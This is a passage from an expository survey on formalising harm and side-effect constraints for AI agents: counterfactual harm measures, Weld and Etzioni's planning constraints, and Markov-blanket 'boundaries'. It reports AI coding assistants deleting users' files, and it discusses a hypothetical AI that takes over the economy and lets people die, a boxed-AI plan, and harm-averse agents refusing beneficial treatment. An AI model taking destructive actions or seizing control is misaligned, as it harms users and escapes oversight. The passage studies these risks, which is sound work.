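Because of the max, only cases where she would have been better off under the default count as harm. If keeping the appointment has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, the robot's expected harm is 0.9, and it falls to 0 once somebody finds that the lift was broken. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. To predict harm before acting, the agent averages $h$ over the possible outcomes.

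### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Either way 80 per cent survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

To calculate the harm, they take no treatment as the default and assume that three traits are independent of each other: being able to survive untreated, being resistant to treatment 1, and being allergic to treatment 2. Out of 100 patients:

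| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without the treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die with or without the treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, and the expected benefit is 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is also the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

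$$E[U \mid a] - E[U \mid \bar a] = E[b \mid a] - E[h \mid a]$$

Each patient's change from the default counts as benefit if it is positive and as harm if it is negative, so the average change is the average benefit minus the average harm. An agent maximising expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

To make the agent's choice reflect the difference, they replace its utility with a harm-penalised utility, $V = U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. In general, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only for at least $1 + \lambda$ more units of benefit. As with the earlier penalties, enough benefit can still outweigh any amount of harm.

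Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk, as their example of an investment assistant shows. Alice has invested 80 dollars and will get back 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Her assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a guaranteed 10 dollars to whatever she gets back, or cancel the investment and return the 80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20. One that subtracts a penalty for variance never takes the free 10 dollars, whatever the size of the penalty. It changes the size of the stake if it tolerates enough risk and otherwise cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, with her original investment as the default, takes the 10 dollars once the weight on harm, $\lambda$, exceeds about 12.

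### What survival rates leave open

A clinical trial would not distinguish the two treatments. In a trial of either one, 80 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 50 per cent of untreated patients. No patient is in both groups, so the trial cannot show whether a patient who died on the treatment would have lived without it. At most 20 per cent of patients could be harmed in this way, because only 20 per cent die on the treatment. There may be no such patients, because everyone who dies on the treatment may be among the 50 per cent who would have died without it. The expected harm of either treatment could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, given the trial results.

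Knowing how the drugs work helps to determine the harm from treatment 1, which is described as never making anyone worse off. It helps less with treatment 2. Even if doctors know that treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients through an allergy, the harm is 0 if only people who would have died anyway have the allergy, and 0.2 if only people who would have survived untreated have it. The figure of 0.1 assumes that having the allergy is independent of whether a patient would survive untreated.

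Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown, so that the agent errs towards causing less harm than its chosen trade-off allows. But this makes harmless treatments look dangerous. With a harm of 0.2 for both treatments, each scores $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1.5 refuses to give even treatment 1.

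They also prove a general result about "factual" objectives, which score an action by its outcome, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Most reward functions in machine learning are factual. If at least two actions besides the default are available and no action is better than another in every circumstance, then for any factual objective there is some environment in which pursuing it does needless harm, meaning that another action would have done less harm without lowering expected utility. The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data but differ in which action does more harm. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. An agent that penalises harm also receives identical data in both worlds, so it can choose correctly in both only if it gets the right causal model from another source.

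Their one experiment with medical data concerns the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose, and they set the default dose to zero. The dose with the best average improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ the best dose fell to 17.3. A somewhat lower dose still cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduced the average improvement by only 2 per cent.

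The harm was small to begin with, which those percentages don't show. The published parameters imply that about four patients in a thousand do worse on 19.3 milligrams than on nothing. The expected harm is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4. The calculation leaves out side effects, which are probably the harm most patients would ask about. The model also assumes that a patient who responds unusually well or badly at one dose does so at every dose, which trials that give each patient a single dose can't confirm.

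### Causing harm without making things worse

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think that the broken lift shows a real defect in the comparative account. In their example, a military drone has to choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the comparative account the drone did not harm them.

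Philosophers of causation have long known this problem as pre-emption. A simple test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, and the bomb fails this test. Joseph Halpern, one of the paper's joint authors, had developed a more permissive test, in which the analyst may hold some other facts at their actual values while changing the action. The rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so on this test the bomb caused their deaths.

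Beckers and colleagues define harm by combining this test with a default utility, a level of welfare the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if her utility ends up below the default and taking that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. If the default is being alive, the drone harmed the refugees.

The definition gives a less obvious result for an autonomous car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path. The car will hit the vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is mildly injured. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him severely. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 with a mild injury and 0 with a severe one. Steering left him better off than not steering would have, so on the comparative account, the car did not harm him. But the car did not in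 fact hit the vehicle, and if we hold that fixed and remove the steering, Bob is unhurt. On the new definition, with a default utility of 1, the car therefore harmed him.

They add a category of "strict" harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The manufacturer can then admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that it was justified. Bob can reply that the manufacturer's model leaves out the option of alerting him, and that he would have swerved round the vehicle if alerted. If he is right about that, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which actions belong in the model, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

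Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can make a harmless action count as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

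Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by counting only some of the causal paths from the action to the victim. If they leave out the bomb's effect on the rebels' attack, the drone counts as having done harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that no rule determines which paths to count, so the modeller can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues accept that the modeller has this freedom and argue that we need it. In one of their examples, a thief steals one dollar from Bob, which stops another thief from stealing two. In another, somebody shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The equations are the same in both, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and fewer would say that the shooter did. If those reactions are right, no formula based only on the equations and utilities can get both cases right.

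### The dispute over baselines

Both camps need a baseline, and neither offers a general method for choosing it. Richens and colleagues use an action as the baseline. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, we compare this with not treating, and find no harm. If a doctor leaves the patient untreated against clinical guidelines, we compare this with the treatment the guidelines require. They see this dependence on a baseline as a strength, because a question like "was the treatment effective?" also makes no sense without a comparison.

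Beckers and colleagues use a level of utility as the baseline. They object that a default action can hide harm. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a rare allergy clearly harms him, but if the standard drug is the default, the action is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues give the obvious answer, which is to pick another default, such as no drug. They object in turn that a default utility can also hide harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague refunds it, Bob ends up at his default utility, so by that measure the theft did not harm him.

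The disagreement affects the two treatments as well. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend their definition to amounts of harm and recalculate the example. They compare each option with all the others and take a cure as the default. The same method gives the figure of 46 in the table, though they do not calculate it.

| Patients harmed out of 100 | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
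|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 20 |

Of the 20 patients who die on treatment 1, 16 would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including the ten who would otherwise have died of the disease, because it pre-empts the disease. Of the 50 who die untreated, only four would have died whichever treatment they received.

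Beckers and colleagues object mainly to the zero for no treatment. With that baseline, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and one that only wanted to minimise harm would, absurdly, do nothing rather than give treatment 2, which saves 30 more people. However, the harm-penalised utility also counts lives saved, so it ranks treatment 2 below doing nothing only when $\lambda$ is above 3. Richens and colleagues find the 16 odd, because treatment 1 leaves no one worse off than no treatment would, and doctors would call such a drug less effective than its rival, not harmful. Their figures fit how doctors talk about side effects, while the other column fits a complaint against a hospital that had a better drug available.

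Changing the default can also reverse a recommendation. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health (utility 1) or kills the patient (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 10 per cent. If the default is full health, the drug falls short by 0.5 and surgery by 0.1 on average, so surgery does less harm. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has lived with the drug for years, the drug does no harm, while surgery falls short by 0.05 on average.

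### Adding up harm across people

A hospital or a company with a fleet of robots has to compare policies that affect many people. The simplest method is to add up everyone's expected harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that this is better than adding up utilities but still inadequate.

They illustrate the improvement with Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five patients. Adding up everyone's utilities favours killing him. Their default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if a patient's "current state" includes dying of the illness. If the default were being cured, as it is for the two treatments, leaving Billy alone would harm five people.

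A sum of harms does not reflect who suffers them. Suppose two delivery services in a city of 100,000 each cause one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people. The first service's victims are a random selection of residents, and the second's are the city's wheelchair users. The sums are equal, but most people would object more strongly to the second case. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty if the average harm in a protected group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than a set margin. In the second case the averages are 1 and 0.01, so the penalty applies, provided that the margin is smaller than the difference and somebody listed wheelchair users as a protected group beforehand.

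Small risks are another difficulty. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that kills its passenger once in a million trips at the speed limit and half as often at 80 per cent of that speed. If a death counts as a million times as bad as a fast trip is good, the slower car is better on both expected utility and expected harm, but buyers prefer the faster one even when they know the figures. Beckers and colleagues accommodate this preference with a weighting function that treats tiny probabilities as zero. In other cases, such as the fear of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people give small risks too much weight, and the function has to overweight them too.

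This may describe how people react, but it is a questionable basis for regulation. As the paper mentions, more Americans died after the attacks because people drove instead of flying. The method is also easy to abuse because it applies the weight separately to each possible situation in the model. A modeller could make the harm from a fairly common accident disappear by splitting it into thousands of rare variants.

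### A definition that trials can measure

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, propose an "interventionist" definition of harm that compares group averages instead of asking what would have happened to each individual. Under this definition, a treatment is harmful if the average utility of the people who receive it is lower than under the existing standard of care. A good randomised trial measures both averages directly, so the definition needs no causal model of individual patients.

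They argue against the counterfactual approach with an invented example that has three options for people with latent tuberculosis. The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics, tuberculosis resistant to weak ones, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without side effects.

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent |
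| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop resistance to strong antibiotics, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak antibiotics, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

On these figures, between half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and between half and two thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

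The argument is strong against rules that count how many people are worse off and change the baseline with each comparison. It is weaker against the approach of Richens and colleagues, who weigh each harm by its size. If the baseline also stays fixed at no treatment, the harm-penalised utility gives every option a single score, so the ranking of options cannot be cyclic.

The interventionist definition also has problems. Both treatments in the earlier example raise average survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so under this definition neither is harmful and they are equally good. The average does not show that treatment 2 kills ten patients in a hundred who would have lived without it. The definition reduces to ordinary expected utility, so its rankings depend entirely on the numbers someone assigns to the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that a suitable choice of numbers can produce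 any ranking of the three tuberculosis options. If the outcomes are scored 1 to 6, all three options tie at 3.5.

Statisticians have had the same argument about personalised medicine. As Beckers and colleagues recount it, Dawid and Senn defend treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to the chance that treatment makes the patient worse. When the only outcomes are recovery and death, the two approaches can differ only if harm is given more weight than benefit, so that killing one patient is considered worse than failing to save another.

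### Harm rates in learning systems

Some researchers have started to build counterfactual harm into systems that learn from data, which requires an assumption about outcomes the data don't record. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that makes an expert choose from a shortlist of answers, such as possible diagnoses. The software does harm when she gets the answer wrong with the shortlist but would have been right without it. They assume that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one if the right answer stays on it. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert is right on her own and the correct answer is missing from the list, so designers can estimate it before anyone uses the software. Nobody can test this assumption, because it concerns the same expert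 facing the same case twice. A weaker version about average success rates is testable, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on harm. The method lets the user set a cap on average harm. In data from two studies with human participants, a lower cap sometimes meant lower accuracy.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a penalty for harm from the reward at each step. The penalty is proportional to the harm rate, which is the probability that the chosen action gives the person a worse result than a reference action would have. In their opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, with a harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate.

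To estimate the harm rate, they assume a correlation between a person's results under the two actions, which no data can reveal. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose one drug is better than another by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one point for each. By their formula, the better drug harms 24 per cent of patients if the correlation is 0, 16 per cent if it is 0.5 and about 1 per cent if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations.

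They tested the method on the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. Their policies, tested with three penalty sizes and three correlations, had harm rates between 0.065 and 0.130 and outcomes between 4.901 and 5.701. The treatment decisions recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

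These harm rates are estimates from the formula, so they show that the learner reduced the quantity it was told to reduce. The policy that ignored harm has a rate of 0.268 at all three correlations. The formula should give three different values, which suggests that the evaluation used one correlation throughout. The harm rate also covers only the result at the same step, so a drug that helps the patient this month but damages their health next year does not raise it.

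### Doing without the concept

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concluded in 2012 that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. He considered two problems especially serious: pre-emption, and distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit. The second problem arises if Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the gift, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

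Beckers and colleagues reply that causal models solve the first problem and defaults solve the second. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is not to have them. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would change, and not giving him the clubs would count as harm. They also argue that we can't give up the concept, because the European Commission's draft of the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times and machines have no informal understanding of the word.

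But in both problem cases, the modeller determines the answer by choosing a default, which facts to hold fixed or which paths to count. This gives some support to Bradley, because the formula for harm adds little once someone has made those choices. A designer who took his advice could leave out the word "harm" and require that the wheelchair user reach the lift no later than she would have if the robot had stayed in its dock. That rule needs no theory of harm, though it still needs a causal model and a baseline. A robot that blocked the corridor would not break the rule if another robot would otherwise have blocked it for just as long.

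## Can others be protected without measuring their welfare?

The rule about reaching the lift protects something more definite than welfare. Some researchers have taken this idea further by listing conditions that an agent must leave as it found them, such as which files exist. Others try to define a boundary around each person that an agent must not cross.

### Conditions an agent must leave alone

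*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical user who tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent does this by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up to tape. A similar accident happened in August 2026, when a developer who wanted to clear junk from a computer lost 700 gigabytes to an AI assistant (Habbe, 2026, *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*). The assistant was Anthropic's model Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

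Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, but it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. With a list of conditions, the agent can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks none of them.

Their stricter constraint is called dont-disturb. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world when the agent receives its command, and $W_j$ the state after its $j$-th action. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

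$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

The symbol $\models$ means "makes true", and $\theta$ (theta) is one way of filling in the variables in $C$. For the disk, $C$ is "$f$ is on tape or $f$ is a file", and $\theta$ picks out a particular $f$, say paper.tex. If paper.tex exists but is not on tape, deleting it makes both halves of $C$ false, so the constraint forbids it. The agent may delete paper.tex if a copy is on tape.

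A dont-disturb constraint forbids only new violations. If the constraint is that nobody else can read a user's files, and one of them is already readable at the start, the agent doesn't have to fix it. An agent that does nothing creates no new violations, so at least one plan satisfies any list of these constraints. For example, dont-disturb($P$) and dont-disturb(not $P$) are compatible, since together they only forbid changing $P$. Constraints that require a condition to be true can conflict, since no plan can make $P$ and not $P$ both true, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent. The drawback of dont-disturb is that it can't express a duty to prevent harm, only a duty not to cause it, because doing nothing always complies.

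The weaker constraint, restore, concerns only the final state, $W_n$. A plan for the goal $G$ satisfies restore($C$) if, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta)$$

An agent looking for a message in compressed mail files may decompress them, but it must compress them again unless the user's goal was to have them decompressed.

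The priority order is dont-disturb, then the user's goal, then restore. An agent refuses a command if it can obey only by deleting files with no backup, but it obeys even if that means leaving a file decompressed. So the agent will set restore aside whenever a command requires it, but won't violate dont-disturb, whatever the gain.

Neither constraint captures the corridor rule. If "the corridor is clear" is a dont-disturb condition, the robot can never enter. If it is a restore condition, the robot can block the wheelchair user for an hour, as long as it has left by the end of its errand.

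### Repairing a plan

The planner builds a plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. If an effect threatens a constraint, the planner has four possible repairs. The examples for "disavow" and "confront" are not in the original.

| Repair | When it works | Example |
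|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The file was already missing, so deleting it changes nothing |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Moving a file overwrites another only if both have the same name, so the agent renames it first |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way | The agent copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it |
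| Refuse | Always | The agent leaves paper.tex alone and looks for another way to free space |

For paper.tex, the planner can only evade or refuse, because the file exists and the delete command has no conditions. Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. But the whole search can take longer than it would without constraints, or never end, because the constraints may rule out the short plans.

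The planner deals with restore only after it has found a plan for the goal. It then adds clean-up steps and abandons any clean-up it can't achieve, so it may choose a messy method when a tidy one was available. Weld and Etzioni found no such failures in the cases they examined. They think this is because most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to reverse.

### What the planner has to know

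These guarantees assume that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action is indivisible and deterministic. The description of each action must also list everything the action changes.

That excludes the corridor, where the wheelchair user moves about on her own. It also excludes most shared computers. A file that someone saves after the agent starts did not exist in $W_0$, so dont-disturb doesn't protect it. The requirement to list every effect is just as demanding. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links that make a folder in one place appear in another. If the description of "delete this folder" omits what happens to files behind such a link, the planner finds no threat and accepts the plan as safe.

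Some tasks also require losses, as when a cook breaks eggs to make an omelette. Weld and Etzioni suggest a further constraint, min-consume, that would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every possible plan.

Weld and Etzioni also consider naming the people a constraint applies to. If it applied to "everyone", the agent would try to stop people from damaging their own files, as a computer does in a small way when it asks you to confirm a deletion. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. Since the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, it might tidy up while they were still working. It might also neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers.

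### A boundary around a person

A list protects only what someone thought to include. Treating rights as boundaries around persons, as Robert Nozick did, seems to require less foresight. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define boundaries mathematically. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders.

The definition builds on the Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. A set of variables is a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside if, once you know their values, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. Critch divides the world at each time step $t$ into four parts: a person's inside $V_t$, her actions $A_t$, her perceptions $P_t$, and the environment $E_t$. Her actions and perceptions together form the boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language explanation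 of his definition, gives the example of shining a light at someone. The light affects her eyes, which are part of the boundary, and her eyes affect her brain.

"Infiltration" is influence from outside that bypasses this route. Critch measures it by

$$I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t)$$

aggregated over time, for example by taking the average. $I$ is the conditional mutual information. It is the number of bits that knowing the environment adds to a prediction of the person's next inner state and action, for someone who already knows her present inner state, actions and perceptions. The opposite flow, "exfiltration", would include reading her mind.

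Suppose that at each step the robot sets its motor to forward or reverse at random. If it shows the setting on a screen, the wheelchair user sees it and decides what to do. Once we know what she saw, the motor setting doesn't help us predict what she does, so infiltration is 0 bits. If the robot instead grips her chair and drags it, the chair's next movement depends only on the motor, and infiltration is 1 bit. If she overrides the motor half the time, it is about 0.31 bits. This calculation treats the chair's movements as her actions. If a robot pushes her into an alcove with a better view, the calculation captures what Nozick would object to, and it doesn't require knowing whether she likes the view.

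The formula gives zero infiltration in two surprising cases. If the robot always drags her forward, its motor setting never varies and so carries no information. A definition based on what would happen if somebody changed the setting would avoid this. The second case, which matters more for the corridor, is when the robot parks in her way. She sees it and stops, so its influence passes entirely through her senses, and infiltration is zero even if she misses her appointment. The same is true if the robot lies to her. One reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that knowing others can hijack you only through your senses doesn't help much.

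Real boundaries also leak, as when viruses enter a person or brain waves leave one. Critch therefore calls his boundaries approximate. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) likewise treats separation as a matter of degree, with a value between 0 and 1 at each point in space. Somebody then has to choose a threshold for any specification based on boundaries.

### A minimal specification for powerful AI

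David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, wants to use boundaries to specify what a very powerful AI must not do. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his statements. He conjectures that people can write down a fairly small set of features of how the world unfolds, such that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. He hopes that violations of human boundaries will supply many of these features. In his plan, the AI stays in a box and people take from it only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet the safety criteria. (Whether anyone could verify such a plan is a question about proofs and models.)

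Such a specification is appealing because it requires very few ethical assumptions. Nobody has to tell the AI what makes a life go well, and people with different values could probably agree that it shouldn't stab or poison them. Dalrymple accepts that this leaves a lot out. By his account, the specification could cover deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing that boundary. Whether a death is covered therefore doesn't depend on how bad it is. A death from a tumour caused by asbestos would presumably be covered, since the fibres came from outside.

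Readers of the compilation proposed harder cases. In one, an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The compilation's author replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the formula for infiltration has no term for promises, and an AI that had promised nothing could let people die in the same way.

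Another case is surgery. A scalpel crosses the patient's boundary whether or not she has agreed to the operation, so an AI that defended boundaries without any notion of consent would have to stop the surgeon. Critch suggests that a crossing is not a violation if it accords with the person's own way of making decisions. His example is two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. This criterion permits ordinary surgery, but it makes the specification less minimal, because someone has to determine how the patient makes decisions and what to conclude if she agreed because the AI had spent months changing her mind.

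Dalrymple also describes an AI that would "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which requires more than not crossing them. To stop a murderer, the AI may have to cross the murderer's boundary. The compilation's author wondered whether the theory should then minimise the total number of violations, which Nozick's constraints forbid, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

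### People who move

A more technical objection is that a fixed Markov blanket can't follow a person whose movements depend on events. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits it to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of the corridor has one variable for the contents of each cell at each time step, and a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. The wheelchair user is in the middle cell and will go left if she hears the lift and right if she doesn't. A blanket around the left-hand cell misses her when she goes right. A blanket around both cells always includes her, but it also includes the other cell, which may be empty or contain the robot. The modeller could add a variable for "the wheelchair user, wherever she is", but that requires already having identified her, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

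John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that a blanket can also consist of quantities calculated from the model's basic variables, such as the temperature of her skin, which is well defined even if nobody knows where her skin is. Demski agreed and withdrew his endorsement of the argument, because it had wrongly assumed that a blanket must consist of the causal model's basic variables.

Demski pointed out that giving up this assumption creates a problem. Critch needs to distinguish what goes in from what comes out, which the arrows of a causal model do. With arbitrary calculated quantities, it isn't clear where the direction would come from. Someone, or some algorithm, also has to pick out "her skin temperature" from all the quantities one could calculate. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of conversations from before he changed his mind, reports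 that Demski knew of no existing framework that defined respect for another agent's boundary but saw no fundamental reason why there couldn't be one.

### Are the boundaries in the world or in the model?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats Markov blankets as the physical boundaries of living things. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) argue that this confuses a feature of a model with a feature of the thing being modelled. In a network of causes, a variable's blanket consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of its effects. In their example of the knee-jerk reflex, a patient's spinal neurons may fire because her brain sent a command or because a doctor hit her knee with a hammer. The hammer is another cause of the command's effect, so it belongs to the command's blanket.

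The rule includes the hammer because, once you know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely. But nobody would call the hammer part of the patient. Critch's formula is less prone to this problem because it predicts the next step from the present one. It still depends on whether the modeller places the wheelchair inside the boundary, on it or outside it. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can simply detect a blanket and read off where an agent ends.

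This may matter less for safety than it does for Friston. A law against assault works without a theory of where a body ends, and a designer could stipulate that the chair counts as part of its user. But then the designer has to add the boundary to the list of things to specify. The designer must also stipulate whose boundaries matter, because objects have boundaries too. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) identifies a cup's Markov blanket with its surface, including the rim and the handle.

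### Finding boundaries in data

Dalrymple's proposal would have to stipulate less if an algorithm could find people's boundaries by itself, but recent tests offer little evidence that one can. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, simulated cell-like chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson measured how much the concentration inside a spot reveals about that in a ring just outside it. If the spot's edge were a Markov blanket, this amount would be close to zero once the state of the edge was known.

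| What we know about the edge | Information shared by inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |
| Flow of chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |

(A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Knowing the flow makes the dependence 73 per cent stronger. The flow is a joint effect of both sides, so once we know it, we can infer more about each side from the other. The hammer belongs in the patient's blanket for the same reason. Pearson found that a band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius separates the spot from what lies beyond. Any medium with only short-range influences would give that result, so it doesn't show that spots are special. The experiment tested Friston's condition, which compares the inside and outside at the same moment, so it doesn't refute Critch's measure. But it shows that a thing's visible edge can be a poor statistical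 boundary.

In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) tried to find agents in unlabelled simulation data. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. This worked for very simple agents, but the program quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun.

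Both errors would matter for a safety specification. If the program merged the wheelchair user with a robot dragging her chair, the dragging would happen inside a single agent and violate no boundary. Zarncke notes that the method fails without enough data on an agent's internal states, which nobody has for people, and that it can't yet find agents in real-world data.

Experiments can reveal more than observation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. Google DeepMind (2022) illustrates this with a mouse looking for cheese in a three-square grid. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting its movements. Kenton and colleagues derive an algorithm that finds agents from such experiments, provided somebody supplies the variables and certain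 assumptions hold. To use it on people, an AI would have to change what their actions achieve and watch how they respond, which would itself interfere with them.

A designer could skip this search and use an ordinary camera system that recognises people, but the boundary would then protect only the people the system recognised.

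## Which logics can express a duty owed to others?

Even a robot that recognises the wheelchair user and has a precise rule about her will sometimes break that rule. Suppose it misses the deadline for clearing the corridor. It could make up for some of the delay by going ahead to hold the lift for her, and most people would say it now ought to do so.

The temporal formula for the corridor rule cannot express the robot's second duty, which is to hold the lift if it doesn't clear the corridor in time. Once the robot is late, the formula stays false whether or not the robot holds the lift. Adding "and if the robot is late, it holds the lift" doesn't help, because a conjunction with one false part is false. The designer could write "either the robot clears the corridor in time or it holds the lift", but this would allow the robot to block the corridor every time, as long as it always held the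 lift. Checking two separate formulas would avoid this problem, but neither would show that holding the lift is second best. The formulas also cannot specify to whom the robot owes the duty.

### Duties that begin with a breach

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In the textbook version, standard deontic logic, O(p) means "it ought to be that p" and is true if p holds in every ideal world, that is, every world where all is as it should be. Anything that follows logically from what ought to be therefore also ought to be. The logic assumes at least one ideal world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

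A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when somebody has broken another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a broken promise to explain why such obligations are hard to formalise. The corridor example raises the same problem. Below, "clear" means the robot clears the corridor in time, and "hold" means it later holds the lift.

| In words | In standard deontic logic |
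|---|---|
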